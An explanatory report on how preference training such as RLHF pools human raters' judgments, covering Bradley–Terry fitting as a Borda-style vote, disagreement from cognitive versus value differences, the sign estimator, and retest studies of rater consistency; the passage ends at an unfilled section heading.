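# Cognitive differences among human raters as a hidden variable in preference training

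## How preference training pools the judgments of many raters

Preference training shapes an AI model's behaviour using people's judgments of its answers. A developer pays or asks people, called raters, to pick the better of two answers to the same request. Training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer the raters picked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022.

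Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. Some want different things from an AI system. Others may want the same things but read the answers differently, or take the word "helpful" to mean something else. The usual method combines all their choices into one training signal without distinguishing between these reasons for disagreement.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

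*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual stages in order. A developer takes a model trained to predict text and fine-tunes it on example answers written by people. These answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer. Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, so the developer next collects comparisons.

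Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows an early Anthropic screen on which a rater talks with a model, receives two possible replies and marks which one they prefer. Many such screens offer a graded scale. A five-point version runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Raters follow a long document of instructions, priorities and corner cases that the developer and a data vendor have agreed on. A small contract with a vendor costs around $500,000.

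In its early work, Anthropic reduced the graded scale to a binary signal before training, as developers did in other projects, so a slight preference for A and a strong one both became "A beat B". Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

From these records the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

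P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance of picking A. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the probabilities.

This fit pools the raters' judgments. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 70 pick A. Those votes alone imply a score gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same whether 70 raters would always pick A and 30 would always pick B, or each of the 100 would pick A 70% of the time. The formula describes the second case and assumes, in the words of Liu and colleagues, that "all annotators share the same latent preference mechanism". They warn that ignoring real differences can bias the scores.

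In the last stage, the AI model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the AI model drifts from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the AI model directly on the comparisons, but it uses the same formula and so relies on the same assumption about raters.

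Researchers have loosened that assumption in several ways. The most common is to give each rater a reliability number, β, which multiplies the gap between the scores. A rater with a high β nearly always follows the shared ranking, while one with a β near zero chooses almost at random. This helps with careless raters, but less with a careful rater who consistently reads medical answers in an unusual way, because a single β can only represent that person as somewhat unreliable. Some newer models let β vary with the topic or the rater's background, and others fit a separate reward function for each person or group.

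### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. Developers reward correctness directly when software can check an answer by running code or comparing a number with the known solution. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on checkable rewards or on rewards graded against a rubric (a written list of criteria) is a standard stage. For work that software cannot check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision.

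The rater may also be another AI model. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. But it also brings in the judging model's biases, so many systems keep some human supervision as a check. Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, since a correct answer can still be unhelpful or badly worded.

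*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives a rare breakdown of the prompts used to distill several specialist "teacher" models into one. The teacher trained by RLHF received 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation, compared with 35% for the agentic-task teacher and 25% for the reasoning teacher. In the second round, which targeted chat quality and vision, the RLHF teacher's share rose to 30%. The smaller Lightning model had no RLHF stage. These figures are shares of prompts in one part of one company's process, and they don't measure how much of the finished model's behaviour comes from human choices.

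The leading closed models are harder to assess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks, but gives no quantities. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before scoring them, and cited evidence that such models generalise better than traditional Bradley–Terry models. The training data still included human comparisons, some from the public voting site Arena, and a better reward model adds no information about why each person voted as they did.

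### Four sources of disagreement

Researchers already sort disagreement among raters in several ways. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides it into noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experience. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator, and separate systematic variation from random variation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), among the few to study preference data directly, found ten types of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. They traced most cases to factors such as underspecified tasks or response style, and concluded that simple noise is a poor general explanation.

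These schemes were not built to separate how people think from what they want. Xu and Jurgens, for instance, place both personality and moral values under the rater's individual identity. A division that suits this question better has four sources of disagreement: value differences, cognitive differences, unclear tasks and noise.

Two raters have a value difference when they still disagree after noticing and understanding the same things. A cognitive difference is a lasting difference in how raters perceive, represent, reason about or introspect on what they judge. A task is unclear when the request or the instructions leave out something any rater would need to know. Noise is variation in one person's choices from one occasion to another, caused by slips, lapses and passing moods.

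Cognitive differences can enter at several points:

- What a rater notices. Lambert lists "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on the choice, among the known problems of preference data. If some people are more prone to it than others, they are in effect judging different texts.
- What a rater takes the words to mean. "Helpful" may suggest a direct reply to one person, and to another everything needed to decide for oneself.
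- How a rater reasons. Two people can notice the same sentence, agree on what "helpful" means, and still draw different conclusions about what the sentence would lead a reader to do.
- How well a rater can report the reasons for a choice. This need not alter the choice, but it limits what anyone can learn by asking.

Disagreements caused by an unclear task overlap with those caused by raters understanding a word differently. Guidelines that defined "helpful" precisely enough would remove some disagreements that otherwise look like lasting differences between raters.

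### One medical question, four pairs of raters

For example, a user might ask whether to worry about a headache that has lasted three days. Answer A is short. It says that most such headaches pass, suggests rest and an ordinary painkiller, and advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week. Answer B fills a page with possible causes and mentions, two lines from the end, that a headache with fever and a stiff neck needs emergency care.

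In the first pair, both raters have read every line, and they agree that B may frighten many healthy people and may also save a few who are ill. They choose differently because their values differ. One thinks the rare emergency matters more and picks B, while the other thinks needless fear matters more and picks A.

The next two raters have no such disagreement, but they differ cognitively, in what they notice. One habitually reads for the gist, misses the line about the stiff neck, and picks A. Her colleague always scans medical text for danger signs, finds the line, and picks B. The first rater would also have picked B if she had seen it.

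In another pair, the raters disagree because the instructions don't say who is asking. One rater pictures an anxious patient and picks A, while the other pictures a nurse who wants a checklist and picks B. In the last pair, both raters prefer B, but one mistakenly clicks A at the end of a long shift.

All four pairs of raters leave the same record: the request, the two answers, one vote for A and one for B. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore treats them identically. Two opposite votes are most probable when the answers' scores are equal, so they pull the scores together. A tie may be a fair summary for the pair who differ over values. It is wrong for the pair with the mistaken click, since both prefer B, and for the pair who noticed different things, since both would prefer B if they had seen the same line.

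### A working test

This report separates cognitive differences from value differences with its own working test, which is not an established instrument. When two raters disagree, each is shown what the other noticed or meant and then judges again. The difference was cognitive if either rater changes their judgment, and one of values if neither does.

The test makes sense only after someone has dealt with noise, by asking the same raters again on another day to see whether they contradict themselves, and with unclear instructions, by stating who the user is. Otherwise, either problem could cause a change of mind. The test can also be wrong in both directions. Some people will switch out of politeness, which makes a value difference look cognitive. Others can't say what drew them to an answer, so their partner has nothing new to consider, and a cognitive difference looks like a difference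 in values.

In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish divergence, the distance between two people's evaluations of the same thing, from misalignment, a mismatch between the mental representations behind those evaluations. If Galileo and Pope Urban VIII assigned different probabilities to the claim that the sun is at the centre of the universe, their divergence would be the difference between those probabilities. Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking people how similar various pairs of things are and comparing the patterns of their answers.

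People can give the same answers while holding different underlying beliefs. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear, so anyone who had asked Galileo and the Pope only for the date of the next eclipse would have concluded that they agreed. People can also share a belief and still reach different judgments. Two people may both believe that scientific research produced vaccines but disagree about making them compulsory because one of them distrusts academic research. If nobody asks about trust, the reason for their disagreement stays hidden.

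Agreement in preference data is therefore weak evidence that raters interpret the answers the same way. Two raters may both pick answer B, one for its warning and the other for its length, and then disagree on the next item. A single comparison is enough to estimate divergence. Oktar and colleagues note that establishing misalignment takes, at the very least, a pattern of divergence across many judgments. They describe RLHF as a method of reducing divergence because it brings a model's outputs closer to what people approve of, though the model may still represent the subject quite differently from how people do.

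They also explain why sharing information may fail to settle a dispute. The stars look the same size all year. Believers in a central earth took this as confirmation, since the earth would then stay at the same distance from the stars. Believers in a central sun did too, because they held that the stars were too far away for the earth's movement to show. In the headache example, the rater who reads for the gist might see the stiff-neck line and still prefer A because she assumes such lines are legal boilerplate. The test would then record a value difference, although the two raters differ over what the line is for. A second round, in which each rater explained how they understood the line, might catch this, but two rounds might not be enough.

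Their distinction differs from the one between values and cognition because, in the vaccine case, they count moral commitments as part of a person's representation of the subject. Two misaligned raters may therefore differ in their values, their thinking or both.

The main limit of the test is that ways of thinking may themselves shape values. Oktar and colleagues observe that what is worth valuing depends on what one is able to represent. Someone who has always found open questions uncomfortable may come to hold, sincerely and on reflection, that good advice is definite advice. That person would keep the same judgment even after being shown everything the other rater noticed and meant, so the test would classify the disagreement as a difference in values. This would be correct for the judgment made that day, but it wouldn't show where the value came from.

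### Why the variable is hidden

A hidden variable affects the judgments but is missing from the data. Raters' ways of thinking are hidden in this sense because, according to Liu and colleagues, a typical preference record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. PRISM, one of the richest public datasets, covers 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries, and was designed to study how preferences vary between people. It adds information about each participant, such as demographic and sociocultural attributes. Age or country may correlate with how someone reads a medical answer, but neither measures how they read it.

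Many datasets hold less than that. Xu and Jurgens cite a review of datasets that keep each rater's labels separate, and only a few of those datasets gave any information about who the raters were. They also caution that recorded disagreement may mix real differences in perspective with confusion and fatigue. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A developer also cannot run the working test on an old dataset, because the test needs the raters themselves, or at least a note of what each rater saw in the two answers.

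## What theory says about pooling raters who differ

A developer who pools votes without knowing why raters voted as they did still gets a definite ranking of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives that ranking. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for hidden variables, which include raters wanting different things, raters judging by different criteria, facts that only the rater could see, and mental processes that make a choice look irrational. A habit of skimming and a political conviction both count as hidden context. The result therefore applies equally to cognitive differences and value differences, and it can't be used to tell them apart.

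### Pooling works like an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way gives higher scores to answers with higher Borda counts. The Borda count comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers.

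Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by the sum of their actual win rates against their rivals. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones, and only a higher score can produce a higher predicted total.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Raters compare every pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for a total of 1.4. C's total is 0.4. B therefore gets the top score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

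Solving for the scores puts B about 0.31 above A and C about 1.24 below A. With these scores, the formula predicts that 42% of raters will choose A over B, but 60% do. One score per answer cannot reproduce all three win rates. B wins every comparison with C, which raises B's score and so also raises its predicted win rate against A.

Electing B is arguably a mistake, because A would beat either rival in a straight vote. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of learned voting rules, lists the failure to elect one among Borda's known defects. But B is also a defensible compromise, because every rater puts it first or second, while 40% put A last. More broadly, according to the review, any method of learning from preferences amounts to some rule for collective decisions, so developers adopt such a rule even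 if they have never thought about voting.

The winner also depends on how often raters compare each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that when the data break the Bradley–Terry assumption, fitting finds the closest match the formula allows, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. In the example, A and B tie if raters compare them twice as often as each of the other pairs. If raters compare A and B more often than that, A wins, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

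Borda elections also reward tactical voting. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a model have the same incentive.

### Majorities, averages and when pooling is harmless

Pooled comparisons also don't reliably produce the highest average benefit, which many people would say should be the aim, whatever the majority thinks. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of the students come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little reading but greatly harms the minority.

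The ranking can go wrong even when the majority and the average favor the same option. In another of their examples, 60% of raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the others, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for B, and a majority prefers it to each of the other two. B still ranks first, because its win rates against the other two options add up to 1.3, while A's add up to 1.2.

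No algorithm can recover the raters' average from comparisons in every case. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, and half the raters value B at 3 while the other half value it at −1. The vote splits evenly, and B's average value is 1. If the two values were 1 and −3, the vote would still split evenly, but B's average would be −1. In Liu and colleagues' view, the central statistical problem with raters who differ is choosing whether to estimate an average, a score for each subgroup, a score for each person, or a compromise that remains acceptable under all of them.

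Pooling still ranks answers by their average value if raters' departures from that average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting this condition, but lasting cognitive differences usually won't. For example, a rater who habitually skips caveats departs from the average in the same direction each time an answer contains them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the pooled ranking can be wrong when the condition isn't met, but it won't always be.

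### Steady raters outweigh wavering ones

Raters also differ in how consistently they follow their own preferences. For example, one of two equal-sized groups rates A a full point above B, and the other rates B a full point above A, so the average gap is zero. The reliability number β, which measures how sharply choices follow the gap, is 0.5 for the group that favours A and 2 for the group that favours B, so the second group chooses its favourite more consistently.

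The wavering group picks A about 62% of the time, and the steady group picks it about 12% of the time. When the votes are pooled, A wins 37% of them, and the fitted gap is ln(0.37/0.63), or about −0.53. The groups are equally large and hold equally strong opposite views, but B comes out clearly ahead because the wavering raters vote against their own preference more often.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that standard fitting gives more weight to raters whose choices are uncertain and less to those with firm preferences, at least in a simplified model where the differences between answers follow a bell curve. In that model, steady raters have too little influence, although they might appear to have too much.

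The two conclusions are compatible because they use different units for preference. Aouad and colleagues measure each rater's preference against a fixed amount of randomness, so a steady rater is by definition one with a strong preference. In those units the gaps in the example are +0.5 and −2, their average is −0.75, and a fitted gap of −0.53 gives the steady group too little weight. If instead both groups care equally and one only chooses more consistently, the correct gap is zero, and the same fit gives the steady group too much weight.

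We can infer only the product of sharpness and gap from raters' choices, because a sharpness of 2 with a gap of 1 produces the same votes as a sharpness of 1 with a gap of 2. Some statistical models, including the one in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), treat steadiness as a mark of expertise. This can mislead, because a rater who always picks the shorter answer is steady but may know nothing about the subject.

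### An error that most raters miss

Suppose answer A is better written than answer B but contains a factual error. Of 100 raters, 60 miss the error and choose A, while the other 40 see it and choose B. The fitted gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41 in A's favour.

If all 100 had seen the error, and 60 of them cared more about the writing, that score would describe the group fairly. But if all 100 would choose B once shown the error, the score has the wrong sign, and training would push the model towards answers that the raters would reject if they noticed the errors.

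Hiring more raters from the same population doesn't help, because the result depends on whether more than half of them notice. With 10,000 raters, the vote would still be close to 60–40, and the developer would only be more confident in the wrong result.

Weighting raters by reliability could make things worse. A method that estimates each rater's β from how well their votes fit a shared ranking will give more weight to raters who agree with the majority. If most raters miss most errors of this kind, the careful minority will look unreliable and lose influence. This follows from the formula, but no one has reported it from a real training run.

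### Why choices don't reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of data about a person's choices would show both what the person wants and where their thinking goes wrong. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases, oversights and slips. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts from them.

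Their opening theorem is that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. The proof is almost trivial, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour regardless. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation cannot help.

A scientist would normally reply that the simplest explanation is the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Some absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

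- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.

Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. A sensible explanation of a real person has to be long, because it must include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what that person will pay for chocolate, and why the same number has less effect for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the sensible ones are long.

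A mirror-image ambiguity also arises in preference learning. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers experts whose advice may need to be trusted, ignored or reversed. If the trust levels are unknown, the comparisons determine the differences between rewards only up to an overall sign, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust level leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

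The 60 raters who chose A may have wanted accuracy and overlooked the error, or they may have seen it and preferred good writing. Most people would ask them and believe the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people read each other's motives fairly well. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how others go wrong, and that these "normative assumptions" don't come from observation.

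In the working test for cognitive differences, each rater sees what the other noticed and then judges again. The test relies on the later, better-informed judgment being a more accurate guide to what the rater values. That assumption is reasonable when the new information corrects a factual error. It is less clearly reasonable when the rater learns of a frightening but very unlikely risk, because fear may distort the judgment as much as the information improves it.

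### Which extra data would help

Better records can resolve some of the ambiguity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what can be learned from anonymous, forced choices between two answers. Such choices determine the overall lean towards one answer, but not how much lasting disagreement there is between raters, or how many had no preference and picked one only because they had to. In a 60–40 vote, the share with no preference could be anything from zero to 80%. If 20 of 100 raters prefer A and the other 80 choose at random, A still gets about 60 votes.

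Asking the same raters again measures the lasting part of their differences. Saravanan and colleagues show that this part equals twice the difference between the rate at which two different raters disagree and the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier vote. Adding a "no preference" button measures the other missing quantity.

The table applies this to four possible explanations for the same 60–40 vote. The assumptions are that raters' memory of earlier votes doesn't affect later ones, and that the raters had already noticed the error in every case except the one where 60 missed it.

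| Story behind the 60–40 vote for A | Raters who switch when asked again | Raters who use a "no preference" button | Forced vote after everyone sees the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste: 60 prefer the better writing | None | None | 60–40 for A |
| Oversight: 60 missed the error | None | None | All choose B |
| Chance: each rater picks A 60% of the time | 48% | None | About 60–40 for A |
| No preference: 20 prefer A, 80 guess | 40% | 80% | About 60–40 for A |

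Raters who differ in taste and raters who overlook something can produce the same votes. Saravanan and colleagues note that lasting disagreement may reflect differing values, but may also come from raters who interpret the task differently or apply different standards. Repeated votes can therefore show how much disagreement there is to explain, but not how much of it is cognitive. Measuring the cognitive part requires finding out what the raters noticed, or telling them what they missed and asking again.

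Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how evidence about a person's thinking can reveal a motive that the choice alone does not. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, a full house. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he must hold the one hand that beats hers. These opposite motives lead to the same call, but we could tell which one she had if we knew whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner.

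For a rater, the equivalent would be a record of which sentences they read and what they took them to mean. Even that record would need interpretation, because a rater can look at a sentence without taking it in. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that looking inside a decision only helps if the observer knows what the parts stand for.

Ratings of strength would let ordinary regression recover the average value that comparisons can miss, if raters scored each answer on a common scale. But *PEBS* (2026), a method for calibrating reward models, starts from the observation that raters use a 0–100 scale differently: some bunch their scores together, some spread them out, and some start from a higher baseline. These differences then become a new hidden variable in place of the one the ratings were supposed to remove.

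*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) concerns reward models that estimate both an answer's average value and the spread around it. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because shifting all the averages, or stretching the averages and spreads together, leaves every predicted choice the same. They can be determined if raters also judge whether each answer clears two fixed thresholds, provided the values follow a bell curve. In practice, two raters might place a threshold such as "acceptable" at different points.

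Another possibility is to offer three answers at once. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), an economic theory paper, assumes that choices come from two systems of thought and that only one underlying preference is at work. Under these assumptions, an analyst can recover the whole ranking by checking how the balance between two options shifts when a third is added. The method works only if we assume how people think, and Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can avoid that kind of assumption.

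### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues add an assumption instead of data. They want to estimate the average value across raters, and they assume that raters' values are distributed symmetrically around it, so for any answer a rater is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it. Individual raters may still disagree by any amount.

Under that assumption, if more than half of the votes favour A over B, then A has the higher average value. The size of the majority is an unreliable measure of how much higher, since it reflects both strength of preference and differences between raters.

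Standard fitting pushes the scores to match the size of each majority. The sign estimator instead checks only whether the answer with the higher score won the vote. A strict count of those wins gives training no slope to follow, so in practice the estimator uses a smooth curve that is made steeper as training proceeds. Nothing else in the training process needs to change, and the method needs no record of who cast which vote.

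Aouad and colleagues ran a test with 200 simulated raters, AI personas that each drew on one real person's answers to about 500 questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other. The researchers fitted a set of preference weights to each persona, treated the average of those weights as the truth, and then tried to recover that average from sampled votes.

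Standard fitting missed the direction of the true average by 63 degrees, and the sign estimator missed it by 41. The sign estimator also reduced disagreement with the population's average preference over pairs of answers from 12% to 8%. With twelve times the variance between personas, disagreement was 18% for standard fitting and 11% for the sign estimator. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the gains don't require it to hold exactly. However, the results rely on a language model's simulation of how 200 people differ, which may leave out differences in attention or understanding that a questionnaire doesn't capture.

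In the worked case with the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, the sign estimator puts A first, in line with the majority. In the case with the steady and wavering groups, it puts B ahead, which is right if steadiness means strong feeling and wrong if it is only a habit. In the case with the missed error, it favours A, as standard fitting does, because 60 of the 100 votes are for A, and changing the fitting rule can't supply a fact that the voters didn't have.

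The symmetry assumption is also weakest where a few raters notice something serious. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a case in which at least 70% of people slightly prefer one option and the rest strongly oppose it. If 70% put the option 1 point above the alternative and 30% put it 10 points below, its average is −2.3, but it still wins about 51% of the votes, and standard fitting gives it a positive score. The sign estimator would choose it too, because the departures from the average are so lopsided that the majority prefers the option with the lower average.

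### What theory leaves to measurement

These results describe what happens if raters differ in certain ways, but not how many raters do. The 60–40 splits and the sharpness values of 0.5 and 2 are illustrations. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theorems on synthetic data, and Aouad and colleagues used simulated people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues came closer to a measurement. They trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, and calculated the share of variation that the text of the answers accounts for. They attributed the rest to hidden context. As a test, they combined comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion so that the request would not reveal the criterion.

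The share explained by the text was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but it fell to 0.53 when Siththaranjan and colleagues combined the two. They also compared reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness data alone. They add that raters who interpret the same instructions differently may create such a mixture without anyone knowing.

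This is good evidence that the method can detect a large difference in criteria that the researchers introduced, but it is a poor guide to how much difference exists in ordinary data. A second version of their model gave 0.63 for the same helpfulness data, so the unexplained share was either 11% or 37%, depending on a modelling choice. Whatever its true size, that share combines taste, oversights, differing interpretations and noise.

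## Repeated ratings and how much disagreement is stable

Having the same people rate the same answers twice shows how much of their disagreement is stable. Disagreement that comes from differences in values, or in how people read or reason, should appear both times, while disagreement that comes from slips and passing moods should mostly disappear. Lasting traits, whether cognitive or moral, can therefore explain at most the stable part.

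### The four parts of a rating

When raters score answers on a scale, statisticians can write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + occasion

The item part is the answer's quality as raters in general see it. The rater part is how harshly a person scores overall, as some people score everything a few points lower than others. The rater-by-item part is a person's reaction to a particular answer, after allowing for that harshness. For example, a rater who reads for the gist might mark down long medical answers but score short ones like everyone else. The occasion part is whatever changes when the same person scores the same answer again.

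Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised a similar division in their 2021 book *Noise*. A judge who gives everyone long sentences adds what they call level noise, which corresponds to the rater part. A judge who is unusually hard on one kind of defendant adds stable pattern noise, which corresponds to the rater-by-item part. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions about the same case. Of the three, only occasion noise fits the usual sense of "noise" as slips and moods.

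If only one person scores each answer, nobody can separate these parts. Having several people score the same answers separates the item and rater parts, but the rater-by-item and occasion parts stay combined unless the same people score the same answers again. This kind of analysis is called generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to AI models that rate text, and distinguishes effects that reorder the items from effects that only move all the scores up or down.

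Suppose the item part makes up 50% of the variance in scores, the rater part 10%, the rater-by-item part 20% and the occasion part 20%. When the same person scores an answer twice, everything except the occasion part carries over, so the retest correlation is 0.8. Two different people share only the item part, so the agreement between raters is 0.5. Their disagreement makes up the other half of the variance. Of those 50 points, 30 would return on a second rating, so 60% of the disagreement is stable. In general:

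stable share = (retest agreement − agreement between raters) / (1 − agreement between raters)

The formula also works for labels and votes, with plain rates of agreement in place of correlations, as long as raters don't remember their earlier answers.

Preference training usually relies on comparisons, where severity cancels out because a harsh rater marks down both answers equally. In the example, that leaves 20 points of rater-by-item variance and 20 of occasion variance, so only 50% of the disagreement would be stable. A study of scores can therefore overstate how much of the disagreement in comparisons is stable.

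The ceiling applies to traits that push a person's judgments in a consistent direction. A trait can also make a person's judgments erratic. A rater who has trouble concentrating on long texts might catch a warning one day and miss it the next. That variation would count as occasion noise even though its cause is lasting.

The ceiling also doesn't limit how differently people read, because different readings can lead to the same vote. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examined the reasons people gave when judging whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference). In about 13% of the dataset, people gave the same label but understood the text differently.

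### How often raters contradict themselves

Researchers in natural language processing rarely collect repeated ratings. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers for *Consistency is Key* (2023) and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave the time between ratings repeated the items within the same session, when raters may remember their earlier answers.

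They then ran their own retest with a two-week gap. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks: whether a text is offensive, what sentiment it expresses, whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and whether an expression refers to something (anaphora). The table shows their agreement rates and the stable share calculated from the formula above.

| Task | Two raters agree | Same rater agrees after two weeks | Stable share of disagreement |
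|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

Raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, and on these figures over three quarters of the disagreement between raters was occasion noise (the same person answering differently at different times). A few careless workers can't account for this, since every rater's self-agreement fell between 67.5% and 81.5%. An earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers found self-agreement of 74.5%.

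Entailment has the largest share of stable disagreement, although it involves little moral judgment. Lasting differences in how people read or reason could explain this. But with 16 people and 50 items per task, the gap between tasks could easily be due to chance. Abercrombie and colleagues also chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the shares may not hold for ordinary items.

The two kinds of agreement were meant to distinguish subjective items from ambiguous ones. An item would be subjective if people disagreed with each other but stuck to their own answers, and ambiguous if they also contradicted themselves. To check this, two researchers with relevant training labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two barely agreed with each other on the sentiment and anaphora items, and the final labels didn't predict either kind of agreement.

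Raters can be confident in one label and equally confident in a different one two weeks later, so confidence is also a poor substitute for a retest. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let people choose more than one label for an item, and in 83% of responses they chose only one. It concludes that much of the variation lies between people rather than in each person's uncertainty. But the entailment raters in the two-week retest, who worked on sentences from the same source, changed 27% of their labels.

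### Retests with AI answers

There is less evidence on how consistently people compare AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same pairs of answers again. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, even before accounting for each person having made several of them. The "slightly better" votes were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" votes to test models. When a developer records both grades simply as a win, as early projects did, this difference in reliability disappears from the data.

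Far more data exist on agreement between raters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, with three experts per pair, and any two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. The ten returning participants agreed with themselves less often, at 68%. Within a single group, raters could agree with each other more than with themselves only by chance, because people share at least as much with their earlier selves as with strangers. The two studies used different people, materials and answer scales, so their results can't be combined in the formula.

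Some disagreement comes from how people use the response buttons. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other picked a side. When both people picked a side, they agreed well. If some raters habitually call ties more readily, a retest would show stable disagreement between people who may see the same strengths in both answers and want the same things. The researchers also excluded a sixth rater, who agreed with the other five less than they agreed with each other. This is a common precaution against careless work, but it would just as easily remove a careful rater who reads in an unusual way.

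### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

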